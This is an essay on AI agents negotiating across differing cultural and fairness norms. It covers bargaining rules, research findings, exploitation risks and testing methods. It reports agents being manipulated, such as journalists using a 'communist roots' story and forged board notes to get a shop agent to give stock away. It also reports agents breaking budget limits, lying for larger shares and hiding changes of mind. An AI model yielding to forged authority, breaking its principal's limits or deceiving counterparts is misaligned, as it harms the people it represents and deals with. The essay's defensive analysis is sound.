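Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, a conflict between sides that follow different but reasonable principles for choosing among good deals. Some demands have no such principle behind them. Suppose one outcome gives the buyer 15 and the seller 10, and another gives the buyer 1 and the seller 11. A seller who insists on the second outcome to gain one point can't defend the demand with any rule that treats the two sides alike, because that outcome has a smaller total, more inequality and a lower minimum.

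The four rules conflict less if one side can compensate the other. In the game above, the buyer could accept Plan A and pay the seller 1.5, leaving each with 2.5, which is better for the seller than either plan alone. In the cup sale, the compensation is made through the price. Late delivery satisfies the utilitarian rule at any price, while the other three rules all give a price of $9.00. But real traders also have standards that are not on the economists' list, and custom may set a quite different price.

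### Agents trained on different rules

Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when agents trained separately by two firms meet. Their agents learned repeated games by trial and error and did not use language. Two of the games, including the prisoner's dilemma, had one obvious way to cooperate. The other two allowed reasonable disagreement about how to cooperate, and one of these was a repeated version of the game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2.

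The researchers tested agents in self-play, with partners trained alongside them, and in cross-play, with partners trained separately. Separately trained agents usually cooperated when there was one obvious way to do so. In games with room for disagreement, agents did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play if their partners followed the same rule, and much worse if their partners followed a different one. Agents with no explicit rule also failed in cross-play, because separate training runs settled on different outcomes.

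An agent could also mistake a different standard of fairness for cheating. In one game, players moved around a grid collecting coins. They earned the most in total by always taking a shared coin together, but this benefited one of them more. A rule that took inequality into account let the player who benefited less occasionally take a private coin. An agent that considered only the total sometimes treated this as cheating and punished it.

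A mismatched pair in this game scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which rule, on a scale where 1 was the best result under at least one of the rules. The pair probably clashed only when the disadvantaged player asked for more equality. If so, testing an agent in only one role could miss the problem.

The researchers then built norm-adaptive agents, each with a list of more than one rule it can act on. An agent starts with one rule from its list and picks again at random if its partner seems to be following another rule on the list. It punishes its partner only if no rule on the list explains what the partner did. In the game with two plans, pairs failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common. In the coin game, no pair with at least one norm-adaptive agent scored below 0.69.

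Picking at random is fairly quick when there are few rules to choose from. If there are two rules and the partner never changes its own, a flexible agent has an even chance of matching it each time, so it needs two picks on average. A mismatch does little harm in a game of many rounds, but a buyer may not give the seller's agent a second chance.

Stastny and colleagues' agents also had an advantage over the cup seller's agent because they knew the other side's payoffs exactly and their designers had supplied a short list of rules. A language model can discuss more principles, but it may not know which one a buyer has in mind or whether he is sincere.

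### The cost of being flexible

An agent that will accept either rule can lose out to one that accepts only its favourite. In the two-plan game, if the seller's agent always chooses B, a flexible buyer's agent will also choose B and get 2 instead of 4.

Better programming can't remove this problem completely. Suppose the buyer and seller have one arrangement for Plan A and another for Plan B, and each is stable, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Now suppose the buyer follows the arrangement for A while the seller follows the one for B. The buyer can't earn more than 2. If it could, it would do better by abandoning the arrangement for B, so that arrangement wouldn't be stable. The same reasoning, applied to the arrangement for A, shows that the seller can't earn more than 1.

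Two agents that both stand firm do no better than if each had given way, and may do much worse. To reach good deals with many kinds of partners, an agent has to depart from these stable arrangements, but then some partner can gain by being stubborn. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability.

### Equal gains or a customary markup

Suppose the buyer and seller of the cups have agreed on eight weeks and know each other's figures. The buyer thinks they should gain equally, which means a price of $9.00 a cup, leaving each of them $2.50 a cup better off. The custom in the seller's trade is to add 50% to cost, so her price is $9.75 on a cost of $6.50.

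The custom spares the buyer from revealing what the cups are worth to him and keeps the seller from charging more to people who need them badly. But it also rewards high costs. For delivery in four weeks, the cost is $8.00 a cup and the customary price would be $12.00, the most the buyer would pay. The seller would gain $4.00 a cup, compared with $3.25 for the later date, so an agent that followed the custom strictly would prefer the four-week date even though its joint gain is smaller.

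Splitting the gains equally avoids that problem, because the seller then does best by choosing the date that is best for the pair. But the split depends on what late cups are worth to the buyer, which only he knows. If he claims they are worth $10.50 instead of $11.50, the "equal" price falls to $8.50 and he saves $500.

With late delivery settled, the result depends on which standards each agent will accept:

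| Seller's agent accepts | Buyer's agent accepts | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markup only | Equal gains only | No deal | $0 | $0 |
| Either | Equal gains only | $9.00 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Markup only | Either | $9.75 | $3,250 | $1,750 |
| Either | Either | $9.00 or $9.75 | $2,500 or $3,250 | $2,500 or $1,750 |

If each insists on a different standard, they lose the joint gain of $5,000 over a difference of 75 cents a cup. A seller who accepts either standard gives up $750 to a buyer who accepts only equal gains, but she earns $2,500 that she would lose without a deal.

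Whether she should insist depends on how likely the buyer is to be rigid. Let *r* be the chance that he accepts only equal gains, and suppose that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either price, which earns her $2,875 on average. Insisting on the markup is better only if

3,250(1 − *r*) > 2,500*r* + 2,875(1 − *r*)

which requires *r* to be below about 13%. She would need to be quite sure that he will give way.

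She may also lose later orders if she wins the argument. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester on customers who had recently paid more for an item that the firm later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. A buyer who pays $9.75 and then hears that someone else paid $9.00 might react similarly.

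The seller can settle much of this in advance by writing a mandate such as "Ask for our usual 50% markup and explain it. You may accept an equal split of the gains instead. Ask me about any other standard." Without such an instruction, the agent itself has to choose between her custom and her profit, and it may not tell her that it did.

### The same rule with different estimates

Two agents that share a rule can still fail to agree if they apply it to different estimates. Xie analyses this in a theoretical model of a sale. The seller's agent estimates what the goods are worth to the buyer and promises to leave him a certain share of that amount. The buyer's agent demands a certain share of its own estimate.

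Suppose both agents think the buyer should keep 20% of the value of the cups. The buyer's agent knows that late cups are worth $11.50 to him, so it will pay at most 80% of that, or $9.20. The seller's agent guesses that they are worth $12.00 to him and asks for $9.60. The agents fail to trade even though both follow the same rule exactly and any price between $6.50 and $11.50 would benefit both sides.

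In general, if the seller's agent promises the share *η* and the buyer's agent demands the share *σ*, they can trade only if

(1 − *η*) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − *σ*) × buyer's estimate

When the two shares are equal, the seller's estimate must be no higher than the buyer's. A better-informed seller won't necessarily sell more, because a sale depends on how the two estimates compare.

Evidence about the value could help save the cup deal, but proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would not, because nobody disputes that. The buyer might show that his shop opens in ten weeks and that he loses 50 cents a cup by waiting eight weeks, which would bring the price down to $9.20. If the seller had good market data, it could lead the buyer's agent to raise its estimate. But if she promises only 15% and he demands 20%, they disagree about the division itself, and better estimates alone may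 not produce a deal.

In Xie's model, a buyer who can't tell whether a seller's agent is showing restraint gives his own agent stricter limits. In one worked example, proof of conduct led the seller to adopt a restrained pricing rule and the buyer to demand 5% of the value instead of 25%. The seller's payoff rose from 0.85 to 1.10, not counting the cost of providing the proof.

All these results come from calculations with assumed values. Xie did not test working agents, and the agents in the model can't change their limits during the sale. Agents that can talk might discover that they are using different estimates, so they should ask about the numbers behind an offer before concluding that the other side is unfair.

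### Ways to settle the dispute

None of these studies compares the possible remedies with one another, so the case for each rests mainly on how it works.

The buyer and seller could agree on the standard before they discuss any price. This is easiest when neither knows whom it will favour. The markup gives the seller more than an equal split of the gains would whenever her cost is over half of what the goods are worth to the buyer. That holds for the cups, but might not hold for the bowls and plates she will sell him next year. A standard that covers all of these goods is easier to accept than one chosen for a single order. The buyer and seller should also agree on which figures count and how each side can check them, or their agents may run into the problem in Xie's model.

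Splitting the difference between the two standards is quicker. Halfway between $9.00 and $9.75 is about $9.38, which gives the seller roughly $2,875 and the buyer $2,125. But people may invent extreme standards. If the seller expected a split, she could claim that her trade always charges double the cost, which would raise her price to $13.00 and the midpoint to $11.00. The buyer's agent should therefore ask for evidence of the custom, such as the seller's prices to other customers, before treating it as a starting point.

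A trade on another issue can sometimes satisfy both standards. Suppose printing the buyer's logo costs the seller 40 cents a cup and is worth $1.10 a cup to the buyer. If she charges $9.75 and prints the logo free, each side gains $2.85 a cup. The buyer gets his equal gains, and both are better off than at $9.00. The seller can still say that she charged her usual 50% markup on the cups themselves, although her markup on the full cost, including the logo, is only about 41%. Such a trade is probably the best remedy when one exists, but the agents have to find it.

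A coin toss is more useful when the sides have no compromise available, as with Plans A and B. For the cups, tossing a coin to choose between $9.00 and $9.75 would give the same average price as splitting the difference but add risk. Both sides would also need a coin that neither could rig, and a principal may dislike explaining to colleagues that chance set the price.

The two could instead ask a mediator to name a fair price, but the mediator would need good information. *Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies a mediator that sets prices over many rounds and sees only whether each side accepts. The paper proves that when buyers' values and sellers' costs may be related, no method of setting prices is guaranteed to find the fairest one from these answers. Any method will, in some markets, keep losing a fixed amount per round on average, however long it runs.

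If the buyer and seller both say yes to $9.00, a mediator learns that both gain, but not how much. Two markets could produce the same answers and still have different fair prices. For cups, costs and values are probably related, since finer cups cost more to make and are worth more to customers. A mediator would therefore need invoices or sales figures as well as answers to its offers. It would also need its own standard of fairness, which the buyer and seller would have to accept before they knew the price.

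### Agreement among simulated cultures

Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might reach agreement by discussing which principle to follow. A team at Peking University has built a similar method, Nash Consensus Negotiation, for disputes about values. Two language models that represent different cultures propose and revise written guidelines until neither can find a better one.

The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. This differs from the Nash rule for dividing gains, and an equilibrium need not be fair. In the two-plan game, A and B are both equilibria because a player who switches alone gets nothing, so the buyer and seller would still have to choose between them.

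In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an early version in detail. They trained one model for each of eight countries, including the United States, China, Iraq and Thailand, on about 150,000 artificial questions and answers based on the World Values Survey. Pairs of models then discussed topics from a set of 457 contentious questions.

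Each model scored a proposed guideline on how close it was to the model's original position and to the other side's guidelines, and on how new it was. Software measured closeness by comparing the meaning of the texts numerically. After each round, the system calculated how much weight each side should put on its guidelines. In one discussion, both models put most weight on respecting sovereignty (0.62 and 0.61).

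Across seven pairs of countries, the method scored 83.9% on a measure of how acceptable each model found the other's answers, compared with 41% or less for two simpler methods. The models also kept slightly more of their original values, 56% compared with 50%. When a US and a Thai model simply debated, their conclusions drifted towards the US position, but with the method they ended nearer the middle. That is an advantage if the aim is to stop one culture's views from dominating a model's answers.

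But these scores measure text, and software that compares texts can rate "we always add 50%" and "we never add 50%" as more similar than two traders would, because the sentences share most of their words. The acceptability score is also indirect. It measures how well each model predicts the other's answers, and someone can easily predict an offer and still refuse it.

The later version, *A Game-Theoretica Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adds large studies with human participants. The team also trained further models on the negotiated answers and reduced the cultural distances it measured by up to 95.53%. A smaller distance isn't always an improvement, because a model meant to represent Thai views may no longer do so if it moves almost all the way to another position.

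Human evaluations make the results more credible, but agreement between the models is still not consent from the people they represent. Zhang and colleagues considered how to obtain participants' consent, but consenting to research does not commit anyone to a bargain. No Thai citizen authorised the Thai model to make concessions or had a chance to refuse the terms, and the model loses nothing if the agreement turns out badly. The model learned from survey answers about values, which don't show what a particular potter needs to earn, and values vary more within countries than between them.

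Zhang and colleagues warn that people could use automated cultural negotiation to favour majority views and silence minorities. A marketplace might do this unintentionally if it announced that simulated Koreans and Americans had agreed on a 40% markup and then made that markup the default for everyone.

The cup seller could still use such a simulation to get ideas. Before writing to Seoul, her agent might simulate an argument about the markup between two models, and the output might include the idea of printing the logo. The agent would then offer the actual buyer $9.75 with a free logo, which the buyer may not want.

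## Protecting the principal from exploitation

An agent that honours unfamiliar customs, apologises for blunt messages and accepts other people's standards of fairness is pleasant to deal with, but it is also easy to cheat. Suppose the cup seller's agent is about to agree on eight weeks at $9.00, which would earn her $2,500. Before confirming, the buyer makes four more requests:

| What the buyer writes | The trick, if he is insincere | Cost to the seller |
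|---|---|---|
| "In our trade, a first order always carries a 5% welcome discount." | An invented custom | $450 |
| "Your last message embarrassed me in front of my director. Another 30 cents off would put it right." | Staged offence | $300 |
| "I accepted plain cartons for your sake, so I hope you'll give me 25 cents in return." | A worthless gift, since he wanted plain cartons anyway | $250 |
| "We pay cost plus 15%, which we put at $7.50. We never depart from this." | Rigid insistence on his own norm | $500 |

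If the agent grants them all, the price falls to $7.50 and the seller earns $1,000. The agent hasn't broken any limit, because her mandate lets it go down to $7.10 before asking her. A story of hardship, such as a shop that may have to close, could work much as the complaint about the message does.

Any of these requests could also be sincere. Welcome discounts may exist in the buyer's trade, and the message may really have embarrassed him. An agent that refused every such request would protect the seller's money but treat honest strangers as cheats.

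### How agents get talked round

Journalists at The Wall Street Journal twice persuaded Claudius, an AI agent that Anthropic had put in charge of a shop in their newsroom, to cut every price to zero, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The first time, they convinced it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they showed it forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, all of which were given away, and it finished more than $1,000 in the red.

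The "communist roots" worked much like an invented custom, because Claudius accepted a story about how it should behave. The nearly 70 journalists who took part were probably more inventive than most buyers, so the episode doesn't show how often an ordinary shop would lose its stock. But a dishonest buyer may not need to be very inventive. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Schneider and colleagues in which people could easily exploit models through adversarial prompts and persistence.

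Understanding the other side better may not protect an agent. Cosentino and colleagues had models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. In some runs, the seller received a ranked summary of the buyer's priorities. The table shows scores for completed deals, where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the best possible result.

| | Seller's score | Buyer's score | Negotiations that failed |
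|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side informed | 0.446 | 0.650 | 13% |
| Only the seller informed | 0.402 | 0.719 | 22% |

With 100 runs in each condition, the fall in the seller's score could be chance, but the information didn't help. The models' written reasoning showed that they mostly understood the buyer's priorities but used this knowledge to please the buyer. Sellers who gave up the car model or interior they preferred got almost the same price as sellers who kept it.

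Cultural knowledge might have the same effect, though this experiment did not test it. An agent that learns that a buyer values harmony may offer whatever seems harmonious without asking for anything in return.

Persuasion can also spread from one agent to another. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an account of research at the software company Salesforce, describes 4,400 simulations of networks of 18 to 42 agents. A single persuasive agent could shift a whole network because the agents it convinced repeated its argument to others. Agents acknowledged changing their minds in fewer than 0.2% of messages. If a buyer convinced one agent in a marketplace that welcome discounts were customary, a seller's agent might later hear the same claim from several others. If her agent was persuaded, the seller might not discover this by reading its messages.

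In a separate test with six models, images made sales pitches about 17% more persuasive. A photograph of a price list could therefore make an invented custom more convincing. (The article's third study, on car sales, reports the same results as Cosentino and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation of them.)

### Broken limits and unequal opponents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep to their limits. They had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property, and told the buyer not to exceed the budget "under any circumstances" and the seller not to sell below the wholesale cost.

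| Model | Buyer exceeded the budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent paid $900. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included budgets below the seller's cost, where the agents should have made no deal. No model exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, so overspending would be less common in a market where most buyers could afford the goods.

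When given large budgets, some of the weaker buyers readily told the seller how much they could spend, even though their instructions said to do so only when necessary. They then paid more than the retail price. The cup seller's agent should likewise keep her urgency private, since sellers who needed cash settled for less in the English and Korean tests.

Stanford HAI also writes that weaker sellers lost up to 14% of their profit, but the figure is a fall in the price they received. It compares GPT-3.5 with the stronger DeepSeek-R1 when each sold to a DeepSeek-R1 buyer, across 39 sales that every pairing of models completed. The loss of profit would be larger. If the cup seller expected $10.00 for four weeks and got 14% less, the price would fall to $8.60 and her gain from $2.00 a cup to 60 cents, a loss of 70%. Weaker buyers paid only 1 to 2% more than strong ones.

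Most of these models are now obsolete. *PieArena* (2026) reports that leading agents negotiate as well as MBA students, so a current agent should make fewer basic mistakes. But an improved agent can still face a better one, as agents using the weaker model did in Project Deal. *AgenticPay* (2026) found large gaps between the newer models it tested.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and his colleagues showed that an agent's losses can depend heavily on its opponent. They ran 15,000 negotiations in which each of five models bought from and sold to all five, including itself. For a third of the items, no price could benefit both sides. In these cases, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss to o3 11.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. Averaged over all five buyers, their rates were one-fifth as high, at 2.3% and 1.9%,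 so all their loss-making sales in these cases were to o3. A test without o3 would have found none.

Conceding quickly didn't secure more deals for buyers. When a deal was possible, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest among the buyers, kept 24% of the joint gain and closed the fewest deals. The buyer that conceded most slowly, o3, kept 47% and closed the most (98%). As a seller, however, o3 conceded fastest and still took 77% of the gain, after opening at about three times its cost. Some buyers would walk away from such an opening price. Five models are also too few to separate the effect of concessions from the models' other differences.

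This doesn't contradict the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that warmer agents reached more deals, because a friendly agent can still hold its price.

### Whether people exploit machines

People may be more willing to take advantage of the seller's agent than of the seller. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues found in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021) that people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans, but cooperated less with AI when they could gain by being selfish. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not machines.

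In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American ones. In one game, the first player could either end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

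| Second players | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

The gap in Japan could be due to chance. People there also felt guiltier about exploiting the AI, rating their guilt over both games in the study at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. The other game, a prisoner's dilemma, gave weaker evidence of a difference between the countries.

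De Melo and Terada, by contrast, found that people in both countries cooperated less with machines. So the seller shouldn't assume that a Japanese buyer won't exploit her agent, and neither study is much evidence of how a buyer in Seoul would behave. Participants in both studies played simple games for small sums and, unlike a regular buyer, had no reputation to protect.

### Accepted tactics and the argument over bluffing

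People also disagree about which tactics are dishonest. In *Extending and testing a five factor model*, MBA students rated 30 deceptive tactics, and their ratings fell into five groups: traditional competitive bargaining, attacks on the opponent's network, misrepresentation, misuse of information and false promises. In *Ethically questionable negotiation tactics in the Austrian workplace*, the answers of 304 respondents supported only three groups, labeled pretending, deceiving and lying.

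A counterpart's nationality can affect how willing negotiators are to use questionable tactics. Cambridge Judge Business School describes an experiment in which American and Chinese participants said how likely they were to use 16 such tactics against an imagined counterpart. The counterpart was either "Justin Adams" or "Jia Liu", located in their own country or the other one. Both groups were more willing to use the tactics against the Chinese counterpart than against the American one. How a buyer treats suppliers at home may therefore be a poor guide to how he will treat a foreign workshop.

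Personal character matters too. Al-Khatib, Malshe and colleagues surveyed US and Belgian managers for *The impact of deceitful tendencies, relativism and opportunism on negotiation tactics* and found that deceitful tendencies and moral relativism predicted opportunism in both countries. But most research in this field relies on questionnaires about attitudes or intentions, as Fleck, Volkema and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth or consequences*. For example, *East–West Differences in “Tricky” Tactics* (Rivers and Volkema, 2013) compared 161 Chinese and 146 Australian participants' ratings of how appropriate various tactics were. Such ratings don't measure what the same people do when money is at stake.

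The hardest case is bluffing about a reservation price. Suppose the seller's agent says, "$9.00 is the lowest she will accept", when her limit is $6.50. *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation* describes an "argument from consent", which holds that negotiation resembles a game whose rules allow players to lie, and that anyone who plays accepts the rules. Albert Carr defended something like this argument in 1968. Most later writers rejected his ideas, although the paper itself defends lying about reservation prices.

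In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, Carson (1993) describes a house seller who calls $90,000 her absolute minimum but would take $80,000. Her claim is a lie by standard definitions, but Carson argues that it usually isn't one, because negotiators don't normally vouch for the truth of such claims. Charles Sherwood replies to this kind of defence in *A lie is a lie* (2022).

The argument from consent seems weakest when the two sides have different norms, because a buyer can't consent to a rule he has never heard of. The seller's agent can easily avoid the problem by saying "we are asking $9.00" and declining to discuss the lowest price she would accept.

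The agent should also avoid paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. "Other shops have asked about these cups" would be paltering if they asked last year and bought nothing. *Artful Paltering* reports that people who palter underestimate how badly others will take it.

### When the agent is the one exploiting

Suppose the buyer comes from a group in which people avoid saying no and think it rude to question a partner's word. The seller's agent could keep proposing extras until he runs out of polite ways to avoid them. It could write "we'll add gift boxes unless you object by Friday", or invent a rise in the price of clay because he won't ask for proof. An agent told only to maximise profit might arrive at such tactics by itself. Haim and colleagues' agent, for example, broke promises to people who mostly kept theirs.

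The extra profit may not last. A buyer who realises what happened can stop ordering, warn others or dispute the contract. The seller can reduce this risk by telling the agent to treat two evasive answers as a refusal, never to count silence as consent, and to offer evidence for any claim about costs without being asked. She will lose a few sales because some evasive buyers were only hesitating.

### What each defence costs

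The seller earlier valued parting on good terms at $400. She guesses that only half of strangers' appeals to custom or hurt feelings are genuine, and that giving money to a liar earns no goodwill. Granting such an appeal is therefore worth $200 to her on average, so she lets the agent give away at most that much on this order, or 20 cents a cup, without asking her.

Software outside the language model needs to enforce the agent's price limits, since Zhu and colleagues' agents broke theirs despite written instructions. Ordinary software can check each offer before it goes out, provided that binding offers are separate from messages, as they were in Bergemann's experiment. The check has to cover the price of the whole package. Otherwise the agent could sell cups for delivery in four weeks at $8.10 each with free shipping worth 30 cents a cup, which would leave the seller with $7.80, below her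 $8.00 limit.

The developer could also keep the limit out of the model's instructions so that nobody can talk the model into revealing it, but the model would have less information for planning. Letting a program choose every price may be a bigger drawback. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested Xia and colleagues' program, which raises a buyer's offer steadily from 50% to 100% of the budget. It reached fewer deals than models that used feedback to improve their own offers. A price limit alone also wouldn't have stopped the four requests, because $7.50 was within the seller's limits.

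If the agent concedes only in exchange for something of value, a worthless gift won't win a concession. The mandate lists what each change is worth to the seller, and plain cartons are worth nothing to her, so the agent gives nothing in return for them. This rule may cause more talks to fail. Cosentino and colleagues made both agents state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. When both knew the other's priorities, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. The rise could be chance, but the requirement brought no clear benefit. Some people would also find it petty to ask for something in return for every small favour, and the $200 allowance lets the agent grant such favours freely.

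The allowance must cover the whole order, because four separate courtesies of $200 would cost $800. It should carry over if the buyer starts a new conversation. The agent should keep it secret, since a buyer who knows about it can ask for all of it every time. A genuinely offended buyer may need more than $200, in which case the agent has to ask the seller.

To check a claimed custom, the agent could ask the buyer for a recent invoice that shows the discount, or consult someone who knows the trade. Asking the buyer risks offending him if he is honest. Suppose this costs $100 of goodwill on average, as in the earlier example of a vague reply. If half of such claims are false and asking exposes all of them, it saves half the claimed amount on average, so it is worthwhile only for claims above $200. The agent can then grant smaller claims from the allowance without disputing them.

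Referring a decision to the seller takes time, and the buyer may go elsewhere while he waits. The seller also may not decide better than the agent. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* describes a study with more than 200 people who preferred an AI advisor that kept them in control, but got better results when an AI negotiated for them. The seller's answers should reach the agent through a channel that the buyer can't use, or he could forge her approval as the journalists forged their board notes.

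Before confirming a deal, the software can also repeat a few of the choices used to test whether the agent understood the principal. If the agent earlier picked eight weeks at $9.00 over four weeks at $10.20 and now picks the reverse, something in the conversation has probably changed its choices.

With these defences, the agent might answer the four requests like this:

| Request | The agent's answer | Cost to the seller |
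|---|---|---|
| Welcome discount | It asks for a recent invoice that shows the discount. The buyer doesn't send one, so it politely declines. | $0 |
| Embarrassing message | It apologises for how the message came across and takes 10 cents off. | $100 |
| Plain cartons | It thanks him. | $0 |
| Cost plus 15% | It offers $8.50 if he pays with the order. Early payment is worth 40 cents a cup to the seller. | $0 |

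The price falls from $9.00 to $8.90 and then to $8.50, but early payment makes up for the last 40 cents. The seller gains $2,400 instead of the $1,000 she would have gained by granting everything. If the buyer sends an invoice, the agent should let her decide on the $450 discount. She may well agree, because the order would still earn her about $2,000.

The buyer may also mean it when he says his firm never pays more than $7.50. Even with these defences, a flexible side can lose to a stubborn one. If the agent holds out for the deal worth $2,400 and the buyer leaves, the seller loses the $1,000 she could have had. Holding out is better on average if the chance that he leaves is below about 58%. The agent has little basis for estimating that chance with a new buyer, so it should ask the seller before letting him go.

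## Testing an agent with partners who follow other norms

The cup seller's defences against cheats could also drive away honest buyers, and her agent may interpret one kind of buyer well and another badly. She can't detect these problems from a few orders, but the company that supplies the agent can test for them by having it bargain many times with partners whose norms and payoffs the company already knows.

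### Pair the norms in all four ways

Norm A is the direct style of bargaining, and norm B is the indirect style, in which bargainers hint through their offers. The tester runs the seller's agent under each norm against buyers who follow each norm, with the same costs and values in every run. These invented figures are average joint gains per cup, with each impasse counted as zero. The most any pair could earn is $5.00.

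| | Buyer follows A | Buyer follows B |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent follows A | $4.80 | $4.00 |
| Seller's agent follows B | $4.20 | $4.70 |

The loss from mixing is the average for the matched pairs minus the average for the mixed pairs:

(4.80 + 4.70) ÷ 2 − (4.00 + 4.20) ÷ 2 = 4.75 − 4.10 = $0.65

On 1,000 cups, that is $650.

A tester who ran only the top row would estimate the loss from mixing at 80 cents, but part of that drop may occur because B buyers are harder to bargain with. If the four figures were $4.80, $4.40, $4.40 and $4.00, the top row would still show a drop of 40 cents, but the loss from mixing would be zero because the mixed pairs would fall halfway between the two matched groups, much as Adler and Graham's US–Japanese pairs fell between the others.

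Placing the expected earnings of mixed pairs halfway is an assumption. In Imai and Gelfand's study, a pair's profit depended more on its less culturally intelligent member. If the weaker side determines what a pair earns, the mixed pairs here should still earn about $4.70, so a clash of norms is still the likely reason for the remaining 60 cents of the shortfall.

The buyer should run on a different model from the seller's agent, because agents built alike may share habits that hide a problem, as Stastny and colleagues' cross-play tests showed. The buyer should also open the talks in half of the runs. If the agent adapts to its partner, the tester can repeat the runs with adaptation switched off to see whether it helps.

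### Vary language and stated culture separately

An agent that does badly with a buyer in Seoul may be reacting to Korean instructions, to Korean messages or to the word "Seoul". Varying the language of the instructions and the language of the messages separately, as in the earlier audit, takes four versions of the test. Also varying whether the agent is told that the buyer is in Seoul, told that the buyer is in Toronto or given no location brings the total to twelve.

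Eom and Khandwekar ran closely matched negotiations that are a good model for these tests, except that the buyer and seller always shared a language. They suggest also pairing a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller, and the reverse.

A scripted buyer works best for testing how the buyer's stated culture affects the agent. If the buyer follows the same rules in every run, but the agent asks for $9.20 when the buyer is described as being from Seoul and $9.00 when the buyer is described as being from Toronto, the place name caused the difference. A longer greeting for the Seoul buyer might be polite, but a higher price would be hard to defend.

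The tester also has to check that the agents used the assigned language. Twelve of the Korean runs with Qwen took place in English. Sinha and colleagues ran language-identification software over every message and found that between 90% and 98% were in the assigned language, depending on the language and game. Their results also varied with the wording of the instruction to bargain in Punjabi. The first player's share of wins was 70.8% with one wording and between 52% and 57% with the others, so a tester who used only the first wording would have reported a large effect of Punjabi.

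Testing twelve versions of all four pairings would take 48 conditions. It would take fewer conditions to run the four pairings in one language, then try the twelve versions on whichever mixed pairing did worst.

### Choose what to measure

The agreement rate is the easiest result to measure, but it can stay the same while the deals get worse. Suppose 90% of pairs agree whether or not their norms match, but matched pairs find the eight-week date and mixed pairs settle for four weeks. The average joint gain is then $4.50 a cup for matched pairs and $3.60 for mixed pairs.

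An agent can also raise its agreement rate by accepting deals it should refuse. *PieArena*, a benchmark built on exercises from MBA negotiation courses, put 232 models through a case in which no deal could satisfy both sides. Only 149 of them walked away every time. Eom and Khandwekar advise against reporting agreement alone, and a fuller set of measures would be:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
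| Agreement | Deals where a deal was possible and, separately, walkouts where it wasn't |
| Joint gain | Both sides' gains added together, with each impasse as zero |
| Each side's share | How much of the joint gain went to the seller and how much to the buyer |
| Concessions by role | How far the seller and the buyer each moved from their opening offers |
| False deals | Cases where only one side thinks there is a deal, or the two sides record different terms |
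| Breaches of mandate | Broken limits, forbidden claims, leaked secrets and approvals the agent didn't ask for |
| Satisfaction | What human partners say about the result and how they got there |

To find false deals, the tester can ask each side separately to write down the final terms. *PieArena* does this and counts an agreement only if every term matches. The tester should log formatting errors separately, because they are a different fault from misunderstanding the buyer. Claude Opus 4.5 met the benchmark's format rules only 68% of the time, and it often failed because it had added an explanation to otherwise correct terms.

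It also helps to ask the agent what the final deal is worth to its principal. In *PieArena*, GPT-4.1 worked this out correctly in about 5% of cases and GPT-5.2 in all of them. An agent that can't calculate this value may miss a good trade even after reading the buyer's hint correctly.

A test that scored only the principal's share could reward bad conduct. In *PieArena*'s contests between models, the side that lied more tended to get a larger share, and the side with the better reputation for repeat business tended to get a smaller one. Both differences were about 2 percentage points for a typical gap in lying or reputation between opponents. Another language model judged the lies and reputations, though the researchers checked its judgements against people's.

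*What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2006) provides a standard questionnaire for measuring satisfaction, the Subjective Value Inventory. The researchers asked students, practitioners and members of the public what mattered to them in a negotiation, and sorted the answers into feelings about the result, oneself, the process and the relationship. *Subjective Value Inventory (SVI)* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2005) asks people to answer even if they reached no agreement. This matters for the cup seller, because a buyer who leaves without cups but feels well treated may come back.

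There is some evidence that such feelings raise later earnings. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) had people negotiate twice. Those who felt better after the first round earned more in the second, individually and jointly, after the researchers controlled for first-round earnings. Good feelings, but not economic performance, also predicted whether people wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again.

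People in different countries may use rating scales differently, so a Korean average of 3.8 and a Canadian average of 4.1 are hard to compare. It is safer to compare Korean buyers who met a matched agent with Korean buyers who met a mismatched one. A company should also ask permission before using the inventory, because Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu's working paper offers it free only for research.

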